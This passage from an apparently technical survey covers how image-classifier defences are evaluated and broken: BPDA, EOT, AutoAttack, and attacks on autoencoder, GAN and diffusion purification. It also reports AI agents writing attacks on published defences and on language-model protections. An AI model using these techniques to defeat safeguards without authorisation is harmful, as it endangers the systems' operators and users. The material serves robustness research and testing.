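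Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that had been presented without proof as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers defeated six of those completely and one partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the claims made for them held up.

### BPDA: a stand-in for the backward pass

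Backpropagation first runs the classifier forward to compute the score and then works backward to compute the gradient. *Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation* (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, leaves the forward pass alone. On the backward pass, it replaces any step that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth function that gives similar outputs. If a defence g only cleans an image, its output is close to its input, so the identity function will often do. The attacker then computes

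∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the cleaned input g(x).

Consider a classifier that rounds its single feature x to one decimal place and computes the score 2·round(x) − 1. At x = 0.62, the rounded value is 0.6 and the score is 0.2. A tiny change to x does not change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack stalls. But there is an adversarial example nearby at x = 0.44, where the score is −0.2. If the attacker treats the rounding as the identity on the backward pass, the slope is 2 everywhere, and the attack lowers x to lower the score. Three steps of 0.06 take x from 0.62 to 0.44.

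| Step | x | Rounded value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The first step makes no visible progress, and the attack continues only because the stand-in supplies a direction. Rounding raises the change needed to make the score negative only from just over 0.12 to just over 0.17, but a plain gradient attack would suggest that no adversarial example exists.

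The forward pass must keep the real rounding. An attacker who also dropped the rounding there would compute a score of −0.04 at x = 0.48 and stop, although the real classifier rounds x to 0.5 and gives a score of zero. Athalye and colleagues found in experiments that using the stand-in on both passes worked far less well or not at all.

BPDA attacked thermometer encoding by replacing each jump from zero to one with a ramp. Without adversarial training, the encoded network had kept 50% accuracy under the designers' attack. BPDA lowered this to 0% at the same perturbation limit and to 1% at half that limit. With adversarial training, accuracy fell from the reported 80% to 30%, well below the roughly 50% of an adversarially trained network with no encoding. The encoded network did worse because the designers had trained it only on examples from their own weaker attack.

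### EOT: averaging over random choices

A defence may also make random choices each time it runs, such as dropping pixels or resizing the image. A gradient from one run fits only that run's choices. *Expectation over Transformation* (EOT) computes the gradient over several runs and follows the average:

∇ₓ (average of f(t(x)) over t) ≈ (1/k) · [∇ₓf(t₁(x)) + … + ∇ₓf(t_k(x))],

where t₁ to t_k are k separate draws of the random transformation.

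Suppose a defence sets each pixel to zero with a probability of one half and doubles the rest, so that a linear classifier's average score stays the same. With 784 weights of ±0.05, the gradient from a single run is zero for about half of the pixels. A one-step attack with budget ε that uses this gradient leaves those pixels unchanged and shifts the average score on later runs by only about 19.6ε. If the attacker averages the gradient over ten runs, the chance that the defence drops a given pixel every time is 1 in 1,024. The averaged gradient then has the right sign for nearly every pixel, and the shift rises to about 39.2ε. For an image with an average score of 3, averaging reduces the budget needed to bring the score to zero from 0.153 to 0.077, the same as without the defence.

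One of the ICLR defences randomly switched off units in the network, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031. Another defence resized and padded each ImageNet photograph at random. Its designers had tested it with adversarial images made to work for a small fixed set of sizes and positions, which left the accuracy at 32.8%. They had called an attack on the full range computationally impossible. EOT reduced the accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten runs.

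An attacker needs a third technique when a defence cleans inputs through a long search that makes gradients vanish or explode. If the cleaning step leaves every output of some function h(z) unchanged, the attacker can search over z instead of pixels and no longer has to compute gradients through that step.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

PGD has settings that a tester can get wrong, above all the size of its steps. Croce and Hein designed *AutoAttack* to run without any tuning. It combines four attacks, and counts an input as fooled if at least one of them succeeds:

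- *APGD with the cross-entropy loss* is PGD with automatic step sizes. It starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when too few steps raise the loss, and then resumes from the best point so far.
- *APGD with a targeted ratio loss* uses the same steps to aim at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- *FAB*, like DeepFool, searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary.
- *Square Attack* uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and may query the classifier 5,000 times per image.

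The ratio loss is a remedy for the scaling problem of the cross-entropy loss. In its untargeted form it is

−(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score),

where z_y is the score of the true class. If the scores are 3, 2 and 1 and the first belongs to the true class, the loss is −0.5. It is still −0.5 if the designer multiplies all the scores by ten. (A two-class classifier has no third score, but for a linear one the tester can calculate the exact answer anyway.)

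Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 published networks that make no random choices. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. The robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group fell by only three points, to 44.0%. Another network had a robust accuracy of 89.5% under APGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0% with the ratio loss, so a tester who used only the first attack would have declared it almost perfectly robust.

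*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard of the same name, built on AutoAttack. Its maintainers run the attacks themselves instead of relying on the designers' figures, and they lower a model's listed accuracy if anyone finds a better attack. The max-norm budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness. But RobustBench lists only robust models, without ordinary networks for comparison, so it doesn't show how much clean accuracy was lost in making the models robust.

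The software also raises a warning when Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, since that is a sign of gradient masking. One network triggered the warning. Its designers had reported 52.4% accuracy, but AutoAttack measured 18.5%, and thirty restarts of Square Attack then lowered it to 7.4%.

### Defences that a fixed suite can overrate

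RobustBench excludes defences that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation loop for each input. Many cleaning defences make random choices or run such a loop, so AutoAttack's good record on other defences does not show that it tests these reliably.

When Croce and Hein tested random defences, they averaged 20 gradients for each APGD step because randomness makes the gradients unreliable. They left out FAB because it stops almost exactly on the decision boundary, where a slight random variation can restore the right answer. With these changes, they measured one defence's robust accuracy at 26.3%, down from the reported 52.8%.

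*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-examines nine defences from the third group, those that adjust the input or the network while classifying. Most of the tests used CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The robust accuracy originally reported was too high for all nine, by 5 to 52 percentage points. Four of the defences weakened a classifier that was already robust. Classifying an image took 2 to 518 times as long with a defence as with the classifier alone.

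A standard tool failed without any visible error in the original test of one of the nine defences. The designers made adversarial images by running AutoAttack on the underlying classifier, then fed them to the full defence. AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it finds no adversarial example, and the classifier was already hardened, so most of the "attacked" images were clean. When Croce and colleagues repeated this procedure, the defence's accuracy was 60.9%, compared with 53.9% for the classifier alone. When they instead used APGD to perturb every image as far as the budget allowed, the defence's accuracy fell to 52.2%, slightly below that of the classifier alone.

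### Why adaptive attacks also fail

By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether this had solved the problem. They picked thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and their attacks reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below the published figure. Most were no more robust than an undefended baseline. Twelve of the thirteen teams behind the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

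Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. They tried to stay close to plain gradient descent and focused on finding the right loss. Designers of defences had often reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Others had built needlessly complicated attacks, or left out a part of the defence that the attack should have included.

An attack can fail because its loss is poorly chosen, even if the attacker optimises that loss perfectly. Suppose a three-class classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and each of the others 0.30 on one altered image. On a second image, it gives the true class 0.45 and one other class 0.55. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the true class's probability, so it is higher for the first image, at about 0.92 against 0.80. But the classifier gets the first image right and the second wrong, so an attack that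 kept the image with the higher loss would discard the one that fooled the classifier. The highest score among the other classes minus the true class's score avoids this problem, because it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack worked on all thirteen defences they tested. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and that someone has to tailor each one to its defence.

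### Can AI agents write the attacks?

*AutoAdvExBench* tests that conclusion. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 51 implementations of published image defences whose code they could still run, and added 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An AI agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images and has to write a program that attacks the defence on those images. A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy.

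General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the researchers built an agent that gets a defence running, makes it differentiable, tries FGSM and then extends this to an iterative attack. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, the agent got 31 of the 51 published defences running in the required form and made 22 differentiable. FGSM worked on 13 and the iterative attack on 11, or about 21% of the 51. Old software was a major obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow. Masked gradients were another. In one case, the model replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented step unrelated to the classifier, and the attack failed.

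Results improved within months. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences and the best combination of agents broke 37%. That combination broke 87% of the simplified defences. These models are more than a year old, so current ones would probably do better. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some of the defences may be robust. Published attacks in the models' training data may also have contributed to some of the successes, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper hardly helped in the first experiments.

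In the separate field of language model protection, *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, and proposes such agents as a minimum test for any defence. The results from both fields count against the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. But if an agent fails to break most published defences, its failure to break a particular one does not yet show that the defence is secure.

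### A checklist

1. State the claim so that others can refute it, with the dataset, the norm, ε, and the attacker's goal, knowledge and queries.
2. Try the attack code first on a linear classifier, for which a formula gives the exact robust accuracy. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) cautions against using ready-made attacks without such validation.
3. Attack the whole defence, with BPDA for steps that lack a useful gradient and EOT for random ones.
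4. Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero, and compare the result with one-step, black-box and random attacks.
5. Count an input as fooled if any attack fools it. Two attacks that each fool half of the inputs may together fool them all.
6. Test the same classifier without the defence, under attacks of equal strength.
7. Design a new attack after every change to the defence.
8. Publish the code and the trained model.

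## Does rebuilding the input with an autoencoder or GAN protect a classifier?

A *cleaning defence*, also called purification, uses a generative model to remove adversarial changes from each input before it reaches the classifier. The model has learned what ordinary images look like, so its designer hopes it will rebuild the picture without the attacker's changes. The pair-averaging defence in the previous section worked on the same principle, but it removed one kind of change completely and let another through. Autoencoders and GANs learn their filter from data, but an attacker can still look for changes that they let through.

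### A filter with an exact solution

A *linear autoencoder* has no nonlinear functions in its layers. If its training data average zero, the filter with the smallest squared reconstruction error keeps only the few directions in which the data vary most, called the *principal components*, and discards the rest of the input. This amounts to multiplying the input x by a projection matrix P. A linear classifier behind the filter has the score

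w·(Px) + b = (Pw)·x + b,

because P is symmetric. The filter and the classifier together are therefore a single linear classifier with weights Pw, and the smallest max-norm budget that reaches its boundary is |(Pw)·x + b| / ‖Pw‖₁.

With two features, w = (3, −1) and b = 0, the input x = (1, 1) has a score of 2. Suppose P projects onto the direction (1, 1), so that it replaces both features with their average. Then Pw = (1, 1), and the filtered score of x is also 2. Without the filter, the attacker needs a budget of 2/4 = 0.5 to bring the score to zero. The best change lowers the first feature and raises the second, giving (0.5, 1.5). The filter turns this back into (1, 1), which restores the score to 2. A larger budget doesn't help this attack, since 1 − ε and 1 + ε average 1 for any ε.

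An attacker who knows P lowers both features instead. The 1-norm of Pw is 2, so a budget of 2/2 = 1 reaches the boundary. The filter doubles the budget the attacker needs, but a test with an unaware attacker would suggest that no budget is large enough. Bhagoji and colleagues (2017) tried this defence on real data in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, using principal components with support vector machines and neural networks. They also reported roughly a twofold gain against an attacker who knew about it.

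The gain comes from the part of w that P removes, here (2, −2). If clean inputs hardly vary in that direction, this part has almost no effect on clean accuracy, but it helps the attacker. The designer could remove it without a filter by replacing w with Pw. Training the classifier on filtered images can have the same result. Each gradient step of logistic regression adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so weights that start at zero stay in the directions that the filter keeps. Such a classifier already has Pw = w, so filtering its inputs gives no further protection.

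A filter can also do harm. In the example, it turns the input (0, 1), which has a score of −1, into (0.5, 0.5), which has a score of 1, so the answer changes without any attack. Filtering can also make an attack easier under a max-norm budget. Let w = (1, 0) and x = (2, 1), and let P project onto the direction (2, 1). The score is 2 with or without the filter, but Pw = (0.8, 0.4) has a 1-norm of 1.2, compared with 1 for w, so the necessary budget falls from 2 to about 1.67. This cannot happen in the Euclidean norm if the filter leaves the score unchanged, because a projection never lengthens a vector.

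A deep autoencoder projects onto a curved surface instead of a flat one, but near a given image it still acts roughly like a matrix J, whose entries give how much each rebuilt pixel changes with each original pixel. The gradient through the autoencoder and the classifier is then Jᵀ∇f, which replaces Pw. Backpropagation can compute this gradient because the autoencoder is an ordinary network, so an attacker can run PGD on the autoencoder and the classifier as if they were one deeper network. Compressing the image into a short code does not prevent this, because each entry of the code depends on weighted sums of hundreds of pixels, in which small changes add up as they do in a linear classifier's score.

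### An autoencoder in front of digit classifiers

Sivaslioglu, Catak and Şahinbaş (2021), in *A Generative Model Based Adversarial Security of Deep Learning and Linear Classifier*, tested autoencoders as filters for logistic regression and a neural network. Their main autoencoder reduced the 784 pixels of an MNIST image to 504 numbers and then to 28, and reversed these steps to rebuild the image. They trained it for 35 passes through the data, then trained the classifiers on the rebuilt images. The neural network had the same layer structure as the autoencoder.

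The study also compared three variants, a sparse autoencoder, a denoising autoencoder and a VAE. A *sparse* autoencoder adds a penalty that keeps most of its units inactive for any one image. A *denoising* autoencoder normally learns to restore corrupted images, but here the researchers did not corrupt the training images. The neural network's accuracies below come from counting the correct answers in the published confusion matrices, which list how often each digit received each label.

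| Filter | No attack | FGSM | FGSM targeted at 5 | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 5.5% | 8.9% | 1.4% |
| Plain autoencoder | 97.6% | 97.4% | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 96.8% | 96.5% | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 96.3% | 96.4% | 29.8% | 29.8% |
| VAE | 69.4% | 67.4% | 68.0% | 64.5% |

The plain autoencoder lowered clean accuracy by about half a percentage point and seemed to make the attacks harmless. Out of 10,000 images, FGSM reduced the number of correct answers by 11 and BIM by 8, while the targeted attack raised it by two. BIM is much stronger than FGSM against the classifier alone but did no more damage here, which suggests that neither attack was aimed at the autoencoder and classifier together.

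The description of the method supports this suspicion. The process diagram shows the attacks acting on the trained classifier, and the text mentions no gradient computed through the autoencoder. It also does not state whether the attacker changed the images before or after the filter rebuilt them. If the changes came before, the results show protection only against an attacker who did not know about the filter. If they came after, the filter could not have removed them, and the classifier should have failed as badly as the undefended network did.

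In the second case, the scale of the pixel values might explain the result. The study gives squared error as the autoencoder's loss, but then says that training used categorical cross-entropy. Keras, the software library used for the network, normally rescales the outputs to add up to one before it computes cross-entropy. Making every rebuilt pixel ten times brighter would then leave the loss unchanged, so training would not keep the rebuilt images on the original scale. If they came out much brighter, an attack of fixed size would be tiny by comparison. The published description has too little detail to settle this, but under either reading the study does not test an attacker who takes the filter into account.

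The preprint by Catak and colleagues cites Athalye and colleagues, who had already shown why such a test is necessary, yet it concludes that the method offers "general, generic, and easy to implement protection". The table supports a much narrower claim, that attacks designed for an undefended network do little damage once an autoencoder is placed in front of it.

### What the logistic regression figures measure

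For logistic regression, the researchers used an attack of strength 50, without giving a norm or a scale. The confusion matrices suggest an improvement from 3.8% accuracy without the filter to 93.0% with it. Three targeted versions of the attack show similar gains:

| Attack on logistic regression | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 3.8% | 93.0% |
| Towards the digit most often confused with the true one | 10.5% | 94.4% |
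| Towards the digit least often confused with it | 18.5% | 95.7% |
| Towards 7 for every image | 17.3% | 96.2% |

The last accuracy figure without a filter includes the real 7s, which the attack pushes towards the correct answer. Without them, accuracy would fall to 7.8%.

The filtered figures are suspiciously high. Logistic regression usually classifies about 92% of clean MNIST digits correctly, yet here it appears to do better under attack. The results are stranger on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. Sivaslioglu and colleagues' matrix for filtered logistic regression under the untargeted attack gives an accuracy of 97.2%, although their unfiltered neural network classified only 88% of clean pictures correctly.

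A possible explanation comes from the class totals in that matrix, which has 892 shirts and 1,108 coats. The Fashion-MNIST test set contains exactly 1,000 pictures of each class, and a random selection of 10,000 pictures from the whole collection would come close to that. The totals would make sense if the researchers had compared the classifier's answers under attack with its answers on clean images, instead of with the true classes. The percentages would then be the share of answers that the attack left unchanged, and robust accuracy would be lower, because some of those unchanged answers were already wrong.

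The study gives two further matrices for unattacked MNIST images, one labelled as without an autoencoder and the other as with one, but the two are identical in all 100 entries. They appear this way in both Catak and colleagues' preprint and the journal version. Both give an accuracy of 98.2%, which is typical of the neural network and well above what logistic regression normally reaches, so they may have come from the wrong model. They also cannot show how much accuracy the linear classifier lost on clean images because of the filter.

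The average over all digits also obscures large differences between them. With the filter in place, the untargeted attack changed fewer than 1% of the answers for 1s but about 27% of those for 5s, and about half of the misclassified 5s were labelled as 8s.

### Why the other autoencoders did worse

The preprint ranks the plain autoencoder first and the VAE last, and attributes the VAE's poor result to such models being meant for other purposes. A simpler explanation is the length of the code. The VAE had a two-dimensional latent space, whereas the plain autoencoder's had 28 dimensions. With only two dimensions, different digits can end up with nearly the same code. Even without an attack, the network recognised only 190 of the 892 images of 5s after the VAE had rebuilt them, and labelled 350 of them as 8s. The experiment therefore does not show that VAEs make worse filters than plain autoencoders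 with codes of the same length.

The drop to 29.8% with the denoising autoencoder seems more likely to come from a failed training run than from a successful attack. The network predicted only 2, 6 or 7, and its predictions were almost the same under both attacks, even though one of them was meant to make it predict 5. Something similar happened on Fashion-MNIST without any attack. Sivaslioglu and colleagues report that the network behind a sparse autoencoder labelled nearly every clean picture as a pullover or a sandal. Its accuracy was 20% both with and without FGSM.

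The plain autoencoder raised the network's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 8% to 86% under FGSM and from 8% to 85% under BIM. This repeats the MNIST result on harder images, but the experiment used the same code, so the same doubt about the attacks applies.

Chen and Sirkeci-Mergen also found large gains under FGSM in an earlier comparison, which Sivaslioglu and colleagues summarise. Autoencoder filtering raised accuracy from 2.92% to 75.52% for a neural network on all ten digits, and from 4.12% to 93.57% for logistic regression on 3s and 7s. The linear example shows how such gains can arise when the attack follows w but the deployed system has the weights Pw.

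### MagNet: filtering and rejecting

MagNet, a defence that Meng and Chen proposed in 2017, uses autoencoders in two ways. *Detectors* reject inputs that an autoencoder cannot rebuild well, or whose classification changes after rebuilding. A *reformer* rebuilds the remaining inputs and passes them to the classifier. The designer can train several autoencoders and pick one at random for each input. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) reports that MagNet had proved effective in a grey-box setting, where the attacker knows everything except the parameters.

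The two-feature example shows the weakness of a detector based on reconstruction error. The unaware attacker's input (0.5, 1.5) is at a Euclidean distance of about 0.71 from its rebuilt version (1, 1), so a detector could reject it. The attacker who knows P submits (0, 0), which lies on the decision boundary. The filter leaves this input unchanged, so its reconstruction error is zero. Moving both features slightly further changes the classifier's answer, and the reconstruction error remains zero. The detector therefore catches only changes that the filter would have removed anyway.

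Choosing an autoencoder at random helps little if the autoencoders have learned similar filters. Suppose the defence picks one of several projections P₁ to P_k, each with equal probability. The average score then has weights (P₁w + … + P_kw)/k, which the attacker can target. Autoencoders trained on the same images tend to keep similar features, so a change that gets through most of them will probably get through the one the defence picks.

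In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) trained their own autoencoders and searched for adversarial images that defeated all of them. They then used these images against MagNet, treating the parameters of its autoencoders as unknown. The attack worked with only slightly larger changes than those needed to fool an undefended classifier. It relied on transfer between autoencoders, as earlier black-box attacks had relied on transfer between classifiers. MagNet was designed for attackers who don't know its parameters, but keeping them secret was not enough to protect it.

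### Defense-GAN: searching for the nearest generated image

Samangouei and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with the generator G of a GAN trained on clean images. A GAN has no encoder, so their defence, Defense-GAN, searches for the latent code whose image is closest to the input x:

z* = the code z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖₂².

The classifier receives G(z*) instead of x. To find z*, the defence starts from a random code and repeats the gradient step

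z ← z − η∇_z‖G(z) − x‖₂²

a fixed number of times L, where η is the step size. The search can get stuck at a poor match, so the defence repeats it from R random starting codes and keeps the best result. With L = 200 and R = 10, for instance, classifying one image takes 2,000 gradient steps through the generator.

If the generator is linear, with G(z) = Az + d, the search has an exact solution. The rebuilt image is d + P(x − d), where P projects onto the directions the generator can produce. A linear autoencoder applies the same kind of projection, so searching for the code instead of computing it with an encoder adds no protection.

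For the two-feature example, let G(z) = (z, z). The squared error is (z − x₁)² + (z − x₂)², and a step size of 0.1 gives

z ← 0.6z + 0.2(x₁ + x₂).

For the unaware attacker's input (0.5, 1.5) and a starting code of 0, the first three steps give codes of 0.4, 0.64 and 0.784. The code approaches 1, so the classifier's score, 2z, approaches its original value of 2. The score is 1.57 after three steps and 1.99 after ten, so the result of a search that stops early depends partly on where it started.

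Samangouei and colleagues argue theoretically that the defence should hardly affect clean accuracy. If training makes the generator's distribution match that of the real images, the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one tends to zero, so real images pass through the filter almost unchanged. They only hypothesise that an attacker's changes to an image follow a different distribution and that the search will therefore reduce them. The argument does not rule out adversarial images that the generator itself can produce.

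Tests of the defence used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and covered three levels of attacker knowledge. A black-box attacker trained a surrogate on 150 images and further synthetic ones labelled by the target classifier. A white-box attacker knew the classifier and the defence, and in the strictest test also knew the random starting codes. The white-box attacks, which did not include BIM, were FGSM, FGSM with a random first step, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change by minimising its size plus a term that rewards misclassification.

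In the black-box tests, FGSM lowered the undefended classifiers' accuracy by up to 70%, and all the defences tested reduced this loss somewhat. Defense-GAN performed consistently across different pairs of classifier and surrogate. Training the classifier on rebuilt rather than original images made little difference, as one would expect if the generator reproduces clean images well.

Samangouei and colleagues also list as an advantage that the search makes gradient-based white-box attacks difficult, which is gradient masking. If each of 200 search steps enlarged the gradient in some direction by 10% during backpropagation, the gradient in that direction would grow by a factor of about 190 million. In the linear case, the attacker can avoid backpropagating through the search, because the final code is the average of the two features and the gradient follows from that formula.

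### Attacks inside the generator's range

An attacker can also avoid the latent search by choosing an image that the generator can already produce. The aim is to find a code z for which

f(G(z)) ≠ y and ‖G(z) − x‖ ≤ ε.

If an adversarial image is itself a generator output G(z), a perfect search for the nearest generated image would return it unchanged to the classifier. In the two-feature example, codes just below zero give such images, and the attacker needs a max-norm budget of just over 1, the same as in the attack through P. The GAN searches of Zhao and colleagues and of Song and colleagues, described in the section on attacks without a small-change limit, also produce images of the form G(z), so a perfect search with the same generator would leave them unchanged too.

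Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images of this kind close to real MNIST digits, which showed that even a perfect version of Defense-GAN would not be safe. The actual defence was harder to attack because its imperfect search did not return the images exactly. They therefore used BPDA against it and succeeded on 45% of the images, whereas they completely defeated the other six defences with masked gradients in their study. The remaining 55% accuracy came at least partly from errors in the search. Such errors are a poor basis for security, because improving the search would bring the defence closer to the perfect version, which they already knew how to attack.

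Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) took the latent search further in *The Robust Manifold Defense*. Their attack looks for two codes, z and z′, whose images are nearly identical but receive very different answers:

maximise the difference between f(G(z)) and f(G(z′)), subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖₂² ≤ η²,

where η now stands for the largest permitted distance between the images. They report that their attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%. This closed most of the gap that Athalye and colleagues had left, and shows that the 55% was a limit of the earlier attack rather than of what an attacker could achieve.

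Such a pair reveals a classifier error only if both images clearly belong to the same class. Any classifier that gives more than one answer on the generator's images has a boundary somewhere, and if the classifier and generator are both linear, one can pick two codes on opposite sides of it that are as close together as one likes. The attack therefore has to find steep changes in the classifier's output or start from images with known labels. Jalal and colleagues also used the pairs for adversarial training, which changes the classifier itself, whereas cleaning changes only its inputs.

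### Attacking the autoencoder itself

An attacker can target the autoencoder instead of the classifier, altering an image so that the autoencoder rebuilds it as a different one. Sivaslioglu and colleagues report that Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on three kinds of VAE and concluded that no attack could both make the VAE reconstruct the target image convincingly and keep the changes to the input imperceptible. DRAW, a model that builds an image in several steps and attends to a different part at each step, resisted best.

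The linear case suggests why complete replacement is hard. To make the filter output Px_t, the rebuilt version of a target image x_t, the attacker needs a change r with

Pr = P(x_t − x), and therefore ‖r‖₂ ≥ ‖P(x_t − x)‖₂.

The change must be at least as large as the difference between the two rebuilt images. If the images show different digits, that difference is usually easy to see.

Fooling the classifier requires a much smaller change than turning the rebuilt image into a chosen target. In the two-feature example, turning (1, 1) into the target (−1, −1) takes a change of 2 per feature, but a change of 1 reaches the decision boundary. The rebuilt image only has to lie on the wrong side of that boundary, even if it doesn't resemble any particular image of another class. An autoencoder that resists replacement attacks may therefore let through the smaller changes that fool a classifier,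 so the difficulty that Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues found is not evidence that a VAE makes a secure filter.

### PixelDefend: choosing more probable pixels

Song, Kim and colleagues (2017) used a different kind of generative model in *PixelDefend*. Their model, a PixelCNN, estimates the probability of each pixel value from the pixels before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole image. Song, Kim and colleagues found that adversarial images tend to be improbable under such a model. PixelDefend goes through the image pixel by pixel and replaces each value with the most probable one within a fixed distance of the original. For example, if a pixel has the value 0.50 and the limit is 0.06, its new value is the most probable one between 0.44 and 0.56. The limit keeps the defence from replacing the picture with a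 more typical one, as an autoencoder can do when its code is too short.

Song, Kim and colleagues reported that PixelDefend raised accuracy under the strongest attack they tried from 32% to 70% on CIFAR-10, and from 63% to 84% on Fashion-MNIST. However, PixelDefend's choice of the most probable value for each pixel changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and backpropagating through the whole sequence of pixels is impractical. Athalye and colleagues again used BPDA, and reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier behind PixelDefend to 9% at a max-norm budget of 0.031.

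When tested in front of an adversarially trained classifier, PixelDefend gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone. Its probability model could identify typical images, but it could not identify which of the remaining changes would move an image across the classifier's boundary. Later defences such as DiffPure also cleaned the input, using a diffusion model.

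## Do diffusion models clean inputs more securely?

PixelDefend keeps every pixel close to its original value. Nie and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach with DiffPure, introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). DiffPure covers the whole image, including the attacker's changes, with random noise, then uses a diffusion model to rebuild a clean picture from what is left.

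### How much noise to add

To clean an image x, DiffPure first adds Gaussian noise up to a chosen time t:

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · n.

Here n is standard Gaussian noise, and α_t falls from 1 at time zero to almost 0 at the end of the diffusion process. DiffPure then runs the reverse process from time t back to zero, removing a little noise at each step, and passes the result to the classifier.

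The choice of t decides what survives. Suppose clean images follow a Gaussian distribution with an average of zero, and let s be their standard deviation in some direction. A perfect reverse process then keeps, on average, the fraction

α_t s² / (α_t s² + 1 − α_t)

of whatever the input contains in that direction. Take a coarse feature with s = 1, which determines the class, and a fine pixel pattern with s = 0.1. At α_t = 0.9999, DiffPure keeps nearly all of the coarse feature and 99% of the fine pattern, so an attack hidden in the fine pattern gets through. At α_t = 0.92, it keeps 92% of the coarse feature but only 10% of the fine pattern, which removes most of the attack and usually preserves the class. At α_t = 0.1, only 10% of the coarse feature remains, and the rebuilt image may easily belong to another class.

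The principal-component filter in the previous section keeps some directions entirely and discards the rest. In this example, DiffPure is a softer version of that filter and has the same weakness. An attacker who knows about the cleaning can change the coarse feature instead, and 92% of that change gets through.

Nie and colleagues proved that clean and adversarial images become harder to tell apart as the noise increases. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) points out that this does not guarantee that the rebuilt image will belong to the original class, because enough noise also makes an image of a cat indistinguishable from one of a dog.

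The web-shop tests in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* show the same trade-off on real images. An AI agent had to pick a product from a page with five photos. An attacker who did not know about the defence had altered one of them. The noise level is a fraction of the diffusion model's full range.

| Noise level | Accuracy lost on clean pages (points) | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
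| 0.025 | 0.4 | 27.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 | 81.7% |

### What the re-evaluations corrected

A white-box attacker needs the gradient through the entire reverse process. DiffPure can take 100 steps for one ImageNet photograph, and ordinary backpropagation would store the network's intermediate results from all of them in memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the *adjoint method*, which treats the reverse process as a differential equation and obtains the gradient by solving a second one. These gradients are approximate, so an attack that uses them can miss adversarial examples.

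Lee and Kim (2023) corrected this in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. Their attack computes gradients through a *surrogate process*, which runs the same diffusion model with fewer, longer steps so that backpropagation fits in memory. The attacker then submits the resulting image to the full defence.

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) deals with the memory limit differently. It stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the others during the backward pass, which takes more time but much less memory. It also adds a loss that rewards pushing the image off course at intermediate steps, so the attack does not depend only on a signal from the classifier at the end of a long chain of steps.

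*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) addresses how testers count successes. DiffPure draws new noise each time, so the same image can get different answers, but earlier tests had judged each image by one random run. In the Gaussian example, suppose a linear classifier answers "positive" whenever the cleaned coarse feature is above zero. With α_t = 0.92 and an input of 1, the cleaned feature averages 0.92 with a standard deviation of about 0.39, so the classifier is wrong in about 1% of runs. If an attacker lowers the input to 0.2, it is still on the correct side of the boundary, but the classifier is wrong in about 32% of runs.

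A tester who runs the defence once has about a two in three chance of seeing this image classified correctly. An attacker who can submit it ten times has a 98% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. If the defender cleans it eleven times and takes a majority vote, the chance of a wrong answer falls to about 10%. Voting makes the answer more stable but does not move the decision boundary. To make most runs wrong, the attacker still has to push the input just below zero, exactly as far as without the defence.

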